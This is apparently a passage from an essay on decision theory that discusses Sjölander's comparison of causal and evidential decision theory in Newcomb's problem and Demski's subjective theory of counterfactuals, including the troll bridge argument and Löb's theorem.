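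The theorem follows mostly from its first assumption, because if everyone knows what each action would bring them and picks the best, nobody could have chosen better. The theorem doesn't cover how to acquire this knowledge. It also can't show that causal models give the right account of consequences, because Sjölander uses a causal model to define what each person would have got. Many causalists would also say that CDT already requires people to use what they know about themselves, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have understood CDT this way.

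The second assumption rules out predictors who respond to an agent's theory, so the theorem does not cover Newcomb's problem. Sjölander analyses that case separately. Both CDT and personal decision theory recommend taking both boxes there, and EDT recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor would expect two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. CDT scores higher when

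Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, teaching people a different theory doesn't change her predictions, so Δ is 0 and CDT scores $1,000 higher. If she can also observe body language or brain activity that the theory affects, Δ may be much larger. At Δ = 0.5, EDT scores $499,000 higher.

This is a clear answer to the policy-maker's question, and a causalist can accept it. Teaching people before the prediction to take one box may cause the predictor to fill more boxes, so CDT would recommend teaching them. It doesn't follow that someone facing a filled box should leave the $1,000. Sjölander's measure changes the agent's theory before the prediction, and two-boxers think that by the time of the choice it is too late to influence the prediction.

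### Counterfactuals without a single right answer

There may be no uniquely correct account. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a subjective theory that treats counterfactuals much as probability theory treats beliefs. The axioms of probability require that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), but they don't determine what probability someone should give to rain before seeing any evidence. Demski looks for a few rules that separate rational counterfactual beliefs from irrational ones, and otherwise leaves agents free to disagree. Demski finds this similar to Jessica Taylor's denial that there are real counterfactuals, though Taylor also seems to treat supposing an action as the same thing as learning that one takes it.

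Write C(A|B) for "if B were so, A would be so". The basic axiom is that

C(A|B) and B together imply A.

A counterfactual whose "if" part is true must match what happens. Emmy can therefore test a belief about the $10 only by taking it, and this version of the theory never forces her to explore.

These rules are weak enough to allow two-boxing, and Demski thinks they are too weak. Suppose that the agent in the example with $1 and $10 takes one box and gets $10. By the axiom, it must accept that taking one box brought $10. If it mostly believes that its choice can't affect the opaque box, it also concludes that taking both would have brought $11. A rival hypothesis correctly predicted the $10 but holds that taking both would have brought only $1. The agent counts that second prediction as a mistake, even though no observation could show that it was wrong. Demski suspects that the agent could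 keep doing this forever.

He therefore wants extra rules that make counterfactual expectations approach conditional ones as the agent learns. They must not force the two to agree inside every supposition, because that freedom is what lets an agent cross the troll's bridge. Suppose that an agent has both a counterfactual and a conditional expectation of 10 for crossing, and of 0 for staying. The argument against crossing begins by supposing that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that crossing yields −10:

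1. Inside this supposition, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10.
2. Its counterfactual expectation doesn't have to follow the proof, so it can stay at 10.
3. The agent therefore crosses because crossing looks best, which is not a dumb reason.
4. The troll leaves the bridge alone, and the agent gets 10.

So a proof that crossing yields −10 would not make it true. Löb's theorem then does not apply, and the argument does not produce a proof. The conditional expectation can remain at 10 when we do not suppose that such a proof exists. The two expectations agree about the real situation, so a bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

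A troll could blow up the bridge whenever an agent's two expectations differ. Demski thinks this would be unfair, because the troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide as EDT does, and EDT agents don't cross, so nobody could cross safely. This defence again depends on a judgement about which problems are fair.

The larger gap is that Demski stipulates the matching expectations of 10 without constructing rules that would lead an agent to learn them while leaving it free to ignore the proof inside the supposition. One idea is to learn from bets that the bookmaker refunds if the agent doesn't take the action. In the Newcomb example, the rival hypothesis would then gain from its correct prediction about one box and lose nothing on its prediction about two. But expectations learned from ordinary conditional bets follow any proof about what the action leads to, which brings back the argument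 against crossing. Demski would need a new kind of bet that avoids this, and hence conditional expectations that don't come from dividing one probability by another. He expects such an agent to need the chicken rule again, though he thinks it could still cross for a good reason.

He also has not proved that an agent of this kind would learn the consequences of its actions. A proof would probably have to assume that no action is catastrophic and that the agent gets good enough feedback about its utility. The proposal does not make the agent choose policies from an earlier standpoint, so the agent would not pay in counterfactual mugging even if the proposal were finished.
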